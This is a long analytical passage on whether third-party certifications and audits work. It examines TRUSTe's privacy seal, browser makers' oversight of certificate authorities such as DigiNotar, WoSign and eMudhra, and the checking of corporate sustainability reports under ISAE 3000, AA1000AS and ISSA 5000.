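The test is whether trustworthy sites receive the seal more often than untrustworthy ones. The result doesn't depend on how many sites hold the seal or how impressive the certifier's rules look.

To find out which sites were trustworthy, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a fresh email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware, and looked for excessive pop-ups, scams and links to other bad sites. Edelman matched SiteAdvisor's ratings with TRUSTe's membership list for more than 500,000 of the most visited sites.

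| | With TRUSTe seal | Without | Share with seal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 | 0.17 percent |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 | 0.38 percent |

The TRUSTe seal failed the test, since untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to carry it. Of the sites with the seal, 5.4 percent were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without it, so a well-informed visitor should have taken the seal as a mild warning.

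Sites with sign-up forms or downloads have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's checks, and their operators may also be more likely to want a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only these sites. The estimated effect was smaller but still statistically significant.

BBBOnLine did better, with only 3 untrustworthy sites among its 287 sites in the sample, or about 1 percent. Edelman attributes this to stricter checks, since applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. But picking sites at random would have produced only about seven untrustworthy ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimated difference was in the opposite direction. The evidence that TRUSTe's seal was a bad sign is therefore much stronger than the evidence that BBBOnLine's was a good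 one.

Edelman also tracked TRUSTe's membership over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4 percent of the 1,554 members in January 2006 were. This fits his explanation of how a poor seal could survive. Reputable companies joined first, and dubious sites could benefit from their reputation until visitors noticed the change. The trend is only suggestive because he had to judge the early members by their later behaviour.

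The study's main weakness is that SiteAdvisor did not measure privacy compliance. TRUSTe's website seal did not limit how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer. One certified site, Maxmoolah, promised users free gifts, and testers who gave it a single address received 485 messages there in a week. Its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so it could do this and still meet criteria based largely on disclosure. Edelman's result therefore shows that TRUSTe's rules did not match what he thinks visitors took the seal to mean, but it does not prove that TRUSTe misapplied them. He has little direct evidence of how visitors understood the seal. He also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

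### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) answered that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every site it certified had to make changes first. It called SiteAdvisor a potentially useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. TRUSTe also responded about the four certified sites Edelman had singled out. It said that two had since left the programme, that it had listed a third, FunWebProducts, in its database by mistake, and that the fourth, Webhancer, would have to submit its software to a new certification programme for downloads.

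Edelman responded in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that TRUSTe had certified Maxmoolah for at least 13 months and Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known to install itself without consent, for at least eight. He also found six sites closely related to FunWebProducts on the member list, apparently through the same error. This error could affect his own figures because he had relied on the list. But even if FunWebProducts and the six related sites were all among his 50 untrustworthy ones, removing them would leave 43 out of 917, or 4.7 percent, still nearly double the rate for sites without the seal.

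TRUSTe's figure of 12 percent is hard to interpret without knowing why those applicants failed. If TRUSTe mainly required changes to the wording of privacy policies, as its emphasis on disclosure suggests, a site could comply without treating its users any better. Edelman counted 3,416 user complaints to TRUSTe since January 2003 and reported that, according to TRUSTe's published conclusions, none had required a member to change its practices or policy. However, TRUSTe said complaints had led it to expel Gratis, so its published record may have been incomplete.

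BBBOnLine, the stricter scheme, had a backlog of applications and had issued only about 700 seals at its peak. It stopped accepting new applicants in 2007 and shut its privacy programme in July 2008. TRUSTe, with around 2,400 members, became a for-profit company the same month. Edelman thinks BBBOnLine closed because too few sites had chosen to join. The seal that was easier to get spread more widely in this case, but one pair of competitors can't establish that lenient certifiers always win.

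### The missed annual reviews

In November 2014 the FTC charged TRUSTe with deceiving consumers. TRUSTe said on its website that it recertified every sealholder each year, but the agency alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after 2008. It agreed to pay $200,000, stop misrepresenting its certification process and corporate status, and accept extra reporting duties for its work under the children's privacy law.

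TRUSTe (2014) said that the missed reviews involved clients with multi-year agreements and made up less than 10 percent of those due in the period. According to The New York Times (2014), its chief executive added that 90 percent of these clients had two-year contracts and so were reviewed every other year. If the percentage is right, TRUSTe had more than 10,000 reviews to do and carried out most of them, so the review process was real but incomplete. But the lapse lasted about seven years, and the FTC made it public. A group of consumer and child health organisations objected that the settlement was too lenient, according to the Center for Digital Democracy's *Consumer, Children’s, and Privacy Groups Challenge Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Settlement*.

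The FTC charged TRUSTe over its statements about itself and did not rule on whether the seal's criteria were adequate. A certifier could therefore have avoided the charges by completing every review on time, even with the same weak criteria.

### Assessments under FTC orders

In settlements in 2011 and 2012, the FTC required Google and Facebook to set up comprehensive privacy programmes and have an independent professional assess them every two years. Officials described these assessments as serious audits, and one official predicted that each might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

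The published versions were disappointing. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, Gray (2018) found that Google's assessors had checked seven points, including whether the company had a written privacy programme, staff working on it, and a process for assessing privacy risks. The public version of the 2012 assessment was 22 pages long, though Google had dozens of offices and many products. It did not mention an FTC case from the same period about Google's treatment of Safari users.

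The companies' managers had chosen the criteria. American accountants already had a detailed set of privacy principles, but their professional rules only recommended using it, and both companies used their own lists. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar certification to a high-jumper designing the bar and then jumping over it. Gray is a former FTC employee, and IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* places her at DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google. She also worked from heavily redacted reports, which may have hidden some testing, but the weak criteria are visible even in those.

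The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy programme for the period in which Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on millions of Facebook users. PwC concluded that the company's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance of protecting users' information, according to The Star's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018). PwC could have reached that conclusion honestly if the criteria covered little of what outside apps did with the data they collected. The FTC, which relied on the assessment, had legal power over Facebook and was therefore in a stronger position than any visitor looking at a seal, but it had still let Facebook choose the criteria.

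The FTC changed the terms in 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over violations of the earlier order. The FTC announced that the new order required the assessor to base its work on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing. A court approved the agreement in April 2020, according to *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (Protti, 2020). A later independent assessment found weaknesses in Facebook's improved programme, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. One critical report is slight evidence that the assessor does more than check the company's own assertions.

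### Compliance as a product, and official certification in Europe

Ari Waldman, an American law professor, argues that such weaknesses affect corporate privacy programmes generally. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) he applied the theory of legal endogeneity to the market in privacy compliance, where companies outsource much of their compliance work to vendors and consultants. He concluded that policies, assessments and paper trails were coming to substitute for real protection of users. TRUSTe had entered this market by 2014. It described itself as a "Data Privacy Management" company and sold software for running privacy controls alongside its certifications, which gave it an interest in finding that clients who bought the software complied.

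The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, provides for voluntary certification of how organisations process personal data. Either a data protection authority or, for an EU-wide seal, the European Data Protection Board (which brings the national authorities together) must approve the criteria. An authority or an accredited certifier can then issue certificates, which last for up to three years. TRUSTe had been free to lower its criteria until enough companies joined, but a European certifier needs a regulator's approval for its criteria. However, sites have less reason to apply, because a certificate does not reduce their responsibility for obeying the law. The Board did not approve the first EU-wide seal, Europrivacy, until October 2022.

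## Website certificates: audits policed by browser makers

In the late 1990s, accountants had little success selling WebTrust, their seal for online shops. They later adapted it for the companies that issue website certificates. This version lasted because browser makers wanted audits and could shut out any issuer whose audit they did not accept. Unlike most online shoppers, browser makers also have staff who understand certificates. Certificates are therefore a good test of whether a party that relies on audits can keep them honest when it has expertise and the power to reject them.

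### What a certificate authority does

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser needs evidence that it has reached the bank and not an impostor intercepting the connection. The bank's server sends a certificate, a small file that ties the bank's domain name to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain, for example by having the applicant put an agreed text on the site. An authority usually keeps its main key, the root, in reserve and uses it to approve intermediate keys, which sign the certificates that websites use.

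Each browser has a list of root keys that it accepts. If a website's certificate doesn't trace back to one of them, the browser shows the visitor a warning instead of loading the page normally.

Any authority on the list can generally issue a certificate for any domain. Even if a bank buys its certificate from a careful authority, an attacker can impersonate the bank with a certificate from a careless one. *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, put the number of companies selling certificates in the hundreds. Suppose a browser accepts 100 authorities, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10 percent, and every website shares that risk.

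### From shoppers to browser makers

The American and Canadian accounting institutes launched WebTrust in 1997. *WebTrust and the “commercialistic auditor”* (Barrett and Gendron, 2006) describes it as an attempt to revive an allegedly declining market for auditors' expertise. The institutes thought they had evidence of demand. According to the Journal of Accountancy, nearly half of online users in the American institute's studies said an accountant's seal would make them more likely to buy online.

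In *Professionalization in Action* (2004), Gendron and Barrett followed the WebTrust project over time and found that the consumer seal largely failed to win support in the marketplace, although later versions attracted more interest. The studies had asked shoppers about a seal that would cost them nothing, but the shops had to pay for it. Small firms faced a charge of around £7,000 when the English, Scottish and Irish institutes adopted WebTrust, according to Accountancy Age's *WebTrust faces legal minefield*. The article also quoted a security specialist who doubted that the seal would satisfy consumers. BBBOnLine charged its smallest applicants $150 for a rival seal. Accountants later reused WebTrust's criteria in the SOC 2 reports that cloud companies give their customers.

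A certificate authority has a much stronger reason than an online shop to pay for a WebTrust audit. A shop could still do business without the seal, but if browsers reject an authority, visitors to its customers' sites will see warnings, so few customers will buy its certificates. The accountants only had to convince a few browser makers that the audit was useful, and those browser makers could then require it of every authority.

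### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

The rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers vote on them. Its Baseline Requirements set minimum standards for how authorities operate. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and other browser makers require authorities to follow them, as Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* explains. Accountants base their audit criteria on the Forum's documents. By 2016, one set of WebTrust criteria combined the Baseline Requirements with the Forum's network security rules, according to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*.

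Many of these rules are specific enough for an auditor to test. For example, an authority must install recommended security patches within six months unless it documents why a patch would do more harm than good. The authority hires the auditor, as a software vendor hires a laboratory under the Common Criteria, and publishes the report. A browser maker that is unhappy with the report can remove the authority from its list.

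The ban on SHA-1 shows how browser makers can enforce audit rules. SHA-1 is an algorithm that condenses a certificate into a short summary, which a certificate authority signs. It was becoming insecure, so in October 2014 the CA/Browser Forum voted to forbid new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016. An authority that broke the ban would get a qualified audit report, and browser makers might refuse the report and stop trusting the authority.

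In February 2016 a payment processor called Worldpay asked for eight new SHA-1 certificates because its older card terminals could not work without them. After discussions in the Forum and in public, the browser makers reluctantly agreed to let the authority Symantec issue the certificates and to accept the resulting qualification in its next audit. They knew in advance what the qualification would mean, and could weigh the risk of eight SHA-1 certificates against the harm to shops whose terminals would stop working. A visitor looking at a privacy seal could not make that kind of judgement.

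### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that supplied certificates to the government and private customers. Attackers controlled some of its outer servers by 17 June 2011, according to the timeline in International Business Times' *DigiNotar Hackers Used 'Advanced Tools' for Intrusion, Report Says*. DigiNotar's daily checks detected an incident two days later. But on 10 July the attackers created a certificate for Google's domains, and they kept creating others, including some for Yahoo and the Tor Project, until at least 20 July. DigiNotar could not guarantee that it had revoked them all.

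In early September, news reports put the number of fake certificates above 500. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla moved to reject every certificate DigiNotar had issued, which in effect ended its certificate business, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. The Dutch government switched to other authorities.

The security company Fox-IT investigated the breach for the government. CIO's *One year after DigiNotar breach Fox-IT details extent compromise* reports that Fox-IT found DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments but had not strictly enforced the boundaries, and its firewall had many exceptions. An outside examiner could have found this by comparing the firewall's rules with the network plan. Browser makers had accepted DigiNotar until the breach, so their conditions had not kept a badly protected authority off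 their lists. Bits of Freedom complained at the time that supervision was limited and that meeting the browser makers' conditions did not guarantee adequate protection against breaches.

### WoSign and the rejected auditor

WoSign was a Chinese certificate authority, and its auditor was the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young (EY). In 2016 Mozilla investigated a long list of faults at WoSign and published its findings with WoSign's replies. Readers can use the list to compare what outsiders noticed with what the auditor reported for several of the faults.

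| Fault | Who noticed it | Did the audit report it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,132 SHA-1 certificates with later expiry dates than the Forum recommended | WoSign | Yes, WoSign told the auditor |
| 392 certificates with duplicate serial numbers | Someone outside WoSign | Yes |
| Wrong or missing identifiers in most certificates, and other departures from the rules | Google, then WoSign when Google asked it to check | No |
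| Applicants could prove control of a domain through any port on its server (72 certificates) | A researcher | No |
| Applicants could get certificates for domains they had not proved they controlled (33 certificates) | An applicant | No |
| Server software almost five years out of date | A researcher, from WoSign's own screenshot | No |

The fifth fault, a very serious one, let WoSign applicants add any domain to an order after they had passed the check. Stephen Schrauger, who controlled only his own pages on the code-sharing site GitHub, used this to get a certificate for GitHub's main domains. WoSign noticed and revoked that certificate the next day because "github" was on a watch list, but it did not look for the cause and issued more bad certificates before fixing the system two months later.

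EY has a partial defence. Mozilla says that an authority must disclose problems to its auditors and that auditors are not responsible for discovering them. The fourth fault did not break the Baseline Requirements as written, because they did not restrict ports at the time. A port is a numbered channel on a computer. An ordinary user of a shared machine can often open a high-numbered one, which is how the researcher got a certificate for a university. The Forum later closed this gap in the requirements, an improvement on the Orange Book, which kept known flaws because fixing them might have reopened the agreement.

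The defence does not cover the wrong identifiers, which an auditor could have found by comparing a few certificates with WoSign's written procedures. Google said a competent auditor should have caught many of these errors. Mozilla also thought the auditor should have noticed the outdated software, but it published no reply from EY, so its verdict on the audits gives only one side.

WoSign also appeared to have deceived the browser makers by backdating certificates. Browsers enforced the SHA-1 ban by checking each certificate's start date, which the issuing authority chooses. Mozilla found 62 SHA-1 certificates dated Sunday, 20 December 2015. WoSign staff normally issued this type of certificate by hand during Chinese working hours, but the times on these 62 were spread over 24 hours.

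Stronger evidence came from Certificate Transparency, Google's system of public logs, which give certificates accurate timestamps. Six of the 62 certificates had log timestamps 10 to 28 days later than the dates WoSign had written. WoSign had issued 898 certificates of this kind with timestamps, and only these six had a gap of more than 51 hours. WoSign blamed the six on delays and a software bug, and maintained that it had validly issued most of the other 56 in 2015.

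Mozilla thought WoSign might have acted partly to avoid a qualified audit. If so, the browser makers' power had given WoSign a reason to deceive its auditor as well as to follow the rules. Mozilla also found that WoSign had secretly bought another authority, StartCom, which then appeared to backdate certificates in the same way.

In October 2016, Mozilla announced in *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) that Firefox would reject any certificate from the two companies dated after 21 October, and that Mozilla would no longer accept audits from EY Hong Kong. In the discussion that Wilson opened on Mozilla's public forum with *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom* (2016), Gervase Markham, who led the investigation, described the audit ban as permanent and worldwide but limited to that office. Before reapplying, WoSign would have to hire a different WebTrust auditor, pass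 a full security audit and log every certificate publicly. Google (2016) also withdrew trust from both companies in stages.

A Common Criteria laboratory that annoyed a vendor risked losing that vendor's next contract. By contrast, EY Hong Kong lost access to every client that needed Mozilla's approval, which should discourage other firms from lenient audits. But Google had found the wrong identifiers in April 2015 and did not report them to Mozilla until August 2016, so Mozilla could not act on those audit failures for 16 months.

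### Entrust and eMudhra

In 2024, Google removed a much larger authority, Entrust. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) described six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, and announced that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after 11 November. Mozilla set a similar cut-off at the end of that month, according to PPC Land's *Chrome and Mozilla to distrust Entrust TLS certificates in late 2024*. Google cited Entrust's publicly disclosed incident reports but no audit findings. Under its policy, Google considers whether an authority's value to Chrome users exceeds the risk of keeping it, so a clean audit alone would not have kept Entrust in Chrome.

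The most recent removal, in October 2026, involved a smaller authority, India's eMudhra. It estimated that customers would need to replace about 30,000 certificates, according to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026). Eight of eMudhra's intermediate keys were so weak that anyone could work them out. Each private key should have been a random 384-bit number, which has about 4 × 10^115 possible values, but one was the number four, and others were 56 and 115. The public key in a certificate is a fixed point on a curve multiplied by the private key, so an outsider could find the first of these by multiplying the point by one, two, three and four until the result matched. Google warned in *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) that anyone could use the keys to impersonate any website until browsers blocked them.

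eMudhra had made the keys in April 2025. By its own account, the flaw went unnoticed for 18 months and survived two independent audits before a researcher found it, as reported by Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. In a preliminary explanation quoted by Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, a company representative blamed the script that staff had followed on the day. An auditor could confirm that staff followed such a script exactly and still miss the flaw, unless someone tested the resulting keys. eMudhra has hired KPMG to investigate, so it is too early to say whether the two auditors skipped a test that their criteria required or whether the criteria did not ask for one.

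Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Bengaluru firm eMudhra's key-making error leaves holes* (2026) reports that nobody had found evidence of misuse by 21 October, and that a protection built into the main browsers would have exposed an attack on their users. Chrome blocked the weak keys and removed the root above them. Google then decided to reject new certificates from eMudhra's other root after 16 November. Google's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* explains that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the eight keys. eMudhra had already said it would leave the business, which brought in 1 percent of its revenue.

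### Do browser makers keep audits honest?

Browser makers can punish certificate authorities, and Mozilla has also punished an auditor, by banning EY Hong Kong. The evidence that such penalties improve audits is much weaker. Ten years after that ban, two audits missed a private key whose value was four. At both WoSign and eMudhra, outsiders found the worst faults, using certificates that anyone could obtain. WoSign's auditor did record two embarrassing faults. An audit that catches a problem early rarely makes the news, so these cases probably make audits look worse than they are.

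The browser makers' advantage seems to come largely from not depending on the audit. They and independent researchers can examine certificates directly and use the public logs to check an authority's account of what it did. The FTC had no comparable public evidence about what outside apps did with Facebook users' data. Auditors are still useful for checking what outsiders can't see, such as an authority's firewall or how its staff handle keys, but DigiNotar and eMudhra had serious faults in these areas.

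Rejecting all of an authority's certificates at once would break the websites of customers who had done nothing wrong, so Google and Mozilla usually reject only new ones at first. Their decision also doesn't apply to other software that keeps its own list of authorities. Brian Fox of the security firm Sonatype told Greig that outdated programs and devices might keep accepting eMudhra's weak keys, whose certificates were not due to expire until April 2040.

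The same power lets a few companies decide which authorities can operate. In 2015, the Forum's rules permitted three types of elliptic-curve key, including P-256. On 3 December 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome would stop accepting authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, as part of preparing for attacks by quantum computers. Websites that depend on such a key have just over three months to get a new certificate, or their visitors will see a full-page warning. The change may well make users safer, but Google can impose it without a vote in the Forum.

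Mozilla handled WoSign more openly. It published its evidence, invited objections and changed some details in response to comments. Kathleen Wilson, who ran its certificate programme, still made the final decision, and explained on the forum that WoSign "has lost my confidence".

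## Sustainability reports: rival standards and the accounting firms

A sustainability report describes a company's effects on people and the environment. Its readers want different things from it, unlike browser makers, who broadly agree on what they want from a certificate authority. An investor may want to know what a carbon tax would cost the company, while someone living beside its factory may want to know what goes into the river. Large companies were already publishing these reports by the late 1990s, mostly by choice, but regulators had not settled what an outside check should cover.

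Accounting firms, certification bodies and specialist consultants offered to check sustainability reports. The accountants usually examined companies' books, the certifiers inspected factories and management systems, and the consultants advised on environmental and social problems.

### An early market with few shared rules

*The assurance market for sustainability reporting* (Journal of Accountancy, 2013) summarises Paolo Perego and Ans Kolk's study of 212 companies from the top half of Fortune's list of the world's 500 largest. The share of these companies with an assurance statement rose from 21.4 percent in 1999 to 55.8 percent in 2008. Over the whole period, accounting firms had 51.7 percent of the market, while specialist consultants and certification bodies together had 33.3 percent. Universities, campaign groups, stakeholder panels and individual auditors had the remaining 15 percent.

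By 2008 most of these companies were buying assurance, but the assurance varied, and many of the assurance statements did not formally follow any single standard.

Perego and Kolk also scored each statement from 0 to 27 on 19 features, such as whether it named the assurer, declared the assurer's independence, summarised the work and gave a conclusion. The average score rose from 9.72 in 1999 to 12.93 in 2008, less than half the maximum. Statements by accounting firms averaged 13.71, those by certification bodies 13.5, those by specialist consultants 10.8 and those by the mixed group 5.89.

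These scores measure what assurers wrote down, which may differ from how well they checked. A consultant who spent months at a client's factories and then wrote a short, informal letter would score badly. The scale also gives points for what accountants habitually put in their reports, yet the accounting firms scored only slightly higher than the certification bodies.

### Coverage and reliability

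Two standards competed for this work. The organisation AccountAbility publishes AA1000AS, a standard for checking whether a report covers what matters to the company's stakeholders, the people who affect the company or are affected by it. The practitioner examines how the company involved these people, decided which issues were important, and responded to them. A client can also ask for a check on specific figures.

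Accountants using ISAE 3000, which the IAASB first issued in 2003, assess whether stated information is reliable when judged against criteria. They and practitioners using AA1000AS both talk about "materiality", but they tend to mean different things by it. Under AA1000AS, a topic is material if it is important enough to belong in the report. Accountants usually ask whether an error or omission is large enough to affect a reader's decisions.

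Suppose a clothing company reports that its shops and warehouses emitted 12,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide last year, and its energy bills support the figure. The factories that dye its cloth have polluted a river, and residents have complained for years, but the report doesn't mention this. A practitioner hired under ISAE 3000 to check only the emissions figure could give a clean conclusion. Under AA1000AS, the report should fail because it leaves out what the residents care about most.

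The next year the company meets the residents and adds a chapter on the river, which says the factories have cut their dye discharges by 30 percent. That number comes from phone calls to the factory managers, and nobody has meter readings. The report now covers the right subject and could pass an AA1000AS review of its coverage. But a practitioner asked to assure the 30 percent figure under ISAE 3000 would have too little evidence to give a clean conclusion.

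A careful accountant might have objected to the narrow scope of the first engagement, but whether to object depends on the accountant's judgement, as with the English-only ClaimSort report.

Providers had commercial reasons to favour different approaches. For *Variation in sustainability assurance practice*, Channuntapipat, Samsonova-Taddei and Turley (2020) interviewed practitioners at five accounting firms and four other providers in the UK. The study drew on the sociologist Andrew Abbott's theory that professions compete for new work by claiming better knowledge than their rivals. On this view, providers use standards partly to attract clients. The accounting firms and their rivals had come to differ in the standards they used, the scope of their engagements, the way they assessed materiality and the make-up of their teams. Practice also varied within each group. The evidence on non-accountants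 is thinner because the study included only one interview at each of the four other providers.

Earlier studies that Channuntapipat and colleagues review found that accountants concentrated on verifying data, while other providers offered more comments and recommendations. Some clients found the recommendations more useful. But a consultant who recommends a new way to measure water pollution this year may have to judge the resulting figures next year, which makes it harder to remain independent.

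### O'Dwyer's study of two accounting firms

Brendan O'Dwyer's *The case of sustainability assurance* (2011) is a longitudinal case study of how practitioners in two of the Big Four accounting firms tried to build this service. O'Dwyer interpreted their work using Power's theory of how subjects become auditable.

The firms started from their knowledge of financial auditing, and O'Dwyer found that they relied on it too much. Their training, techniques and some of their internal control procedures made it harder to develop methods suited to the new subject. Because the assurance standards gave only vague guidance, practitioners often had to use tacit knowledge, experienced judgement that is hard to write down, and were uncomfortable making such highly subjective assessments of whether the evidence was good enough.

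The difficulty arises partly because most sustainability data lacks the support of double-entry bookkeeping, as Canning and colleagues point out. A company that sells goods on credit records both the sale and the customer's debt. An auditor can compare the two entries, look for the later payment and write to the customer. If a site manager leaves a worker's injury out of the safety log, there may be no second entry to expose the omission. In addition, much of a sustainability report is narrative, and practitioners had few criteria for deciding which errors in it were material.

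Financial auditors often set a numerical threshold for materiality, because nearly everything in a set of accounts is in the same currency. The quantities in a sustainability report, such as tonnes of carbon, litres of water and deaths at work, have no common unit. An error of 2 percent in a company's emissions may not matter to anyone, but leaving out one death among 50,000 workers would matter a great deal.

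Both firms publicly acknowledged that traditional financial auditing was not enough on its own. They proposed that "expert" stakeholders assess whether the report was complete and auditors assess whether its data was reliable. In effect, the firms wanted to bring the main focus of AA1000AS into an accountant's engagement. But many practitioners doubted the expertise of the stakeholders, who would be partly responsible for completeness under the plan.

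O'Dwyer concluded that the services were fragile and questioned whether the Big Four could in practice achieve the aims they claimed for sustainability assurance. The study covers only two firms at an early stage. Still, firms have little reason to publicize the limits of a service they sell, so their public admissions are fairly strong evidence that the limits were real.

In a later study of one Big Four firm, Canning, O'Dwyer and a third co-author found that practitioners with no background in financial auditing used intuition to decide what was material, then used the firm's structured audit methods to justify the decision. Accountants and non-accountants on a team also worked towards a shared view. The researchers think this largely eased the tension between structure and judgement that earlier research had described.

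Channuntapipat and colleagues also found that the internal conflicts O'Dwyer described had eased. They attribute this to heavier reliance on firms' own standards and methodologies, which fits Power's account of how trial and error becomes formal method. However, neither study tested whether the reports had become more accurate. A team can agree on which errors are material and still be wrong, and a method that practitioners apply after reaching a decision may do more to defend the decision than to improve it.

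### More companies, mostly at the same depth

The newest international figures come from an annual survey of about 1,400 large companies in 22 jurisdictions. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) runs it with American and British accounting bodies, all of which have an interest in this market's growth. IFAC's *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the companies obtained assurance on at least some of their sustainability information for 2024, and that audit firms carried out 59 percent of the engagements.

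Morrison (2026), in *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve*, adds that the proportion with assurance was 51 percent in 2019, and that new legal requirements in Turkey and India explain much of the latest rise. Audit firms' share is calculated from the number of reports, so a provider that writes three separate reports for one client is counted three times. That share grew partly because the firms' rivals issued fewer reports per company.

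Among the 100 largest listed companies in the United States, by contrast, 88 percent of those that reported on sustainability obtained assurance, but audit firms issued only 32 percent of the assurance reports.

Engagements have become more common but not more thorough. Limited assurance accounted for 83 percent of them in 2024, the same as in 2019, and for 99 percent in the United States. The rest includes reasonable assurance and a "moderate" level, associated with AA1000AS, that some providers offer. Reasonable assurance made up less than a tenth of engagements in 2023.

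IFAC's *The State of Play* (2025), which covers 2023, allows a closer comparison of audit firms with everyone else.

| Assurance reports for 2023 | Audit firms | Other providers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of reports | 674 | 545 |
| Used ISAE 3000 | 92 percent | 38 percent |
| Of those, applied the accountants' ethics code or an equally demanding one | 98 percent | 24 percent |
| Gave limited assurance | 97 percent | 63 percent |
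| Gave a modified conclusion (qualified, adverse or disclaimed) | 0 | 4 |

Only 4 of the 1,219 reports contained a modified conclusion. This doesn't prove that the practitioners were lenient, because companies can correct mistakes before the report comes out, and clean opinions are normal in financial audits too. But companies can also keep doubtful information out of the scope, and a reader of the finished report can't tell which happened.

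Audit firms gave limited assurance more often than their rivals did, so their larger market share has not brought deeper checking. The assurance levels may not be fully comparable, though, because a provider that doesn't follow ISAE 3000 may call its work "reasonable assurance" without meeting the IAASB's definition.

### ISSA 5000

In November 2024, the IAASB issued ISSA 5000, a standard written specifically for this work. According to ESG Post's *ISSA 5000*, it takes effect for engagements covering periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. For a company whose financial year starts in January, the first report affected is the one on 2027, which most readers will see in 2028.

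Most of the material in ISSA 5000 comes from older standards. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025) describes it as combining elements of ISAE 3000 and ISAE 3410, the board's standard for greenhouse gas statements, with basic concepts from its financial auditing standards. ISAE 3410 will lapse when ISSA 5000 takes effect. ICPAK, Kenya's accounting institute, also lists AA1000AS as an influence in its *Bulletin on the International Standard of Sustainability Assurance 5000 (ISSA 5000)*.

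The IAASB's chair, Tom Seidenstein, and the accounting scholar Warren Maroun defend this borrowing in a chapter on the new standard (in *Assurance and Its Contribution to Sustainable Development*). They argue that directors and practitioners already understood the principles, that regulation was moving quickly and the market needed a standard soon, and that research had already found benefits from existing assurance practice. The first two are good practical reasons, but they would apply to almost any established method, even one that fitted the subject badly. The practitioners O'Dwyer studied understood financial auditing very well, and their reliance on it was part of the problem.

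ISSA 5000 addresses some of the older complaints. It covers narrative statements and forecasts as well as measurements, and it treats omitted information as a possible misstatement. Practitioners can give reasonable assurance on some parts of a report and limited assurance on others, if they identify which parts received which level. Non-accountants may also use the standard. Seidenstein and Maroun say the board avoided reserving it for financial auditors partly because the market was still changing and partly because competition is good for the market. They also say that practitioners should not treat the standard as a checklist.

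The standard's treatment of omissions only partly matches that of AA1000AS. A practitioner judges an omission against the reporting criteria, so if those criteria don't cover the river, leaving it out may not count as a misstatement. The standard also allows engagements on selected parts of a report, and companies may supplement published reporting rules with their own criteria. The clothing company could therefore still ask for assurance on its emissions alone, although Seidenstein and Maroun say practitioners must satisfy themselves that clients are not using an engagement to legitimise greenwashing.

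### The European requirement

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, approved in 2022, required many companies to report on their environmental and social effects and to obtain limited assurance on those reports. Under the original timetable, set out in Compliance & Risks' *EU Omnibus I Finalized*, the European Commission was to adopt a limited assurance standard by October 2026 and, if a study found it feasible, a reasonable assurance standard by October 2028.

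The European Commission planned to build on ISSA 5000 before the accountants had finished it. In a letter of March 2024, it asked Europe's audit regulators what the EU should add to the standard and what it might remove (European Commission, 2024). The IAASB issued the final text eight months later. The SEC had accepted COSO's framework after a decade of use, whereas the Commission was planning around a draft, though one made largely from familiar parts.

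In 2025, as part of a wider effort to reduce the burden of EU rules on business, the Commission proposed dropping the deadline for a limited assurance standard and issuing guidelines first. Accountancy Europe, the European accountants' federation, responded with its *Letter to CEAOB on sustainability assurance guidelines and standards* (2025), which called for consistent, high-quality engagements across the EU.

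The final law restored a deadline, now 1 July 2027, but dropped the move to reasonable assurance. EY's *CSRD simplified* (2026) notes that the Commission can no longer adopt a reasonable assurance standard. The law, in force since 18 March 2026, also limits the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*.

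On 12 November 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on the draft assurance rules, including the audit regulators' proposed changes to an international standard. The consultation runs until 18 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026). The Commission said it stopped at limited assurance because this "keeps the requirement on companies proportionate", as quoted in Sustainability Online's *European Commission opens consultation on sustainability reporting assurance standards* (2026).

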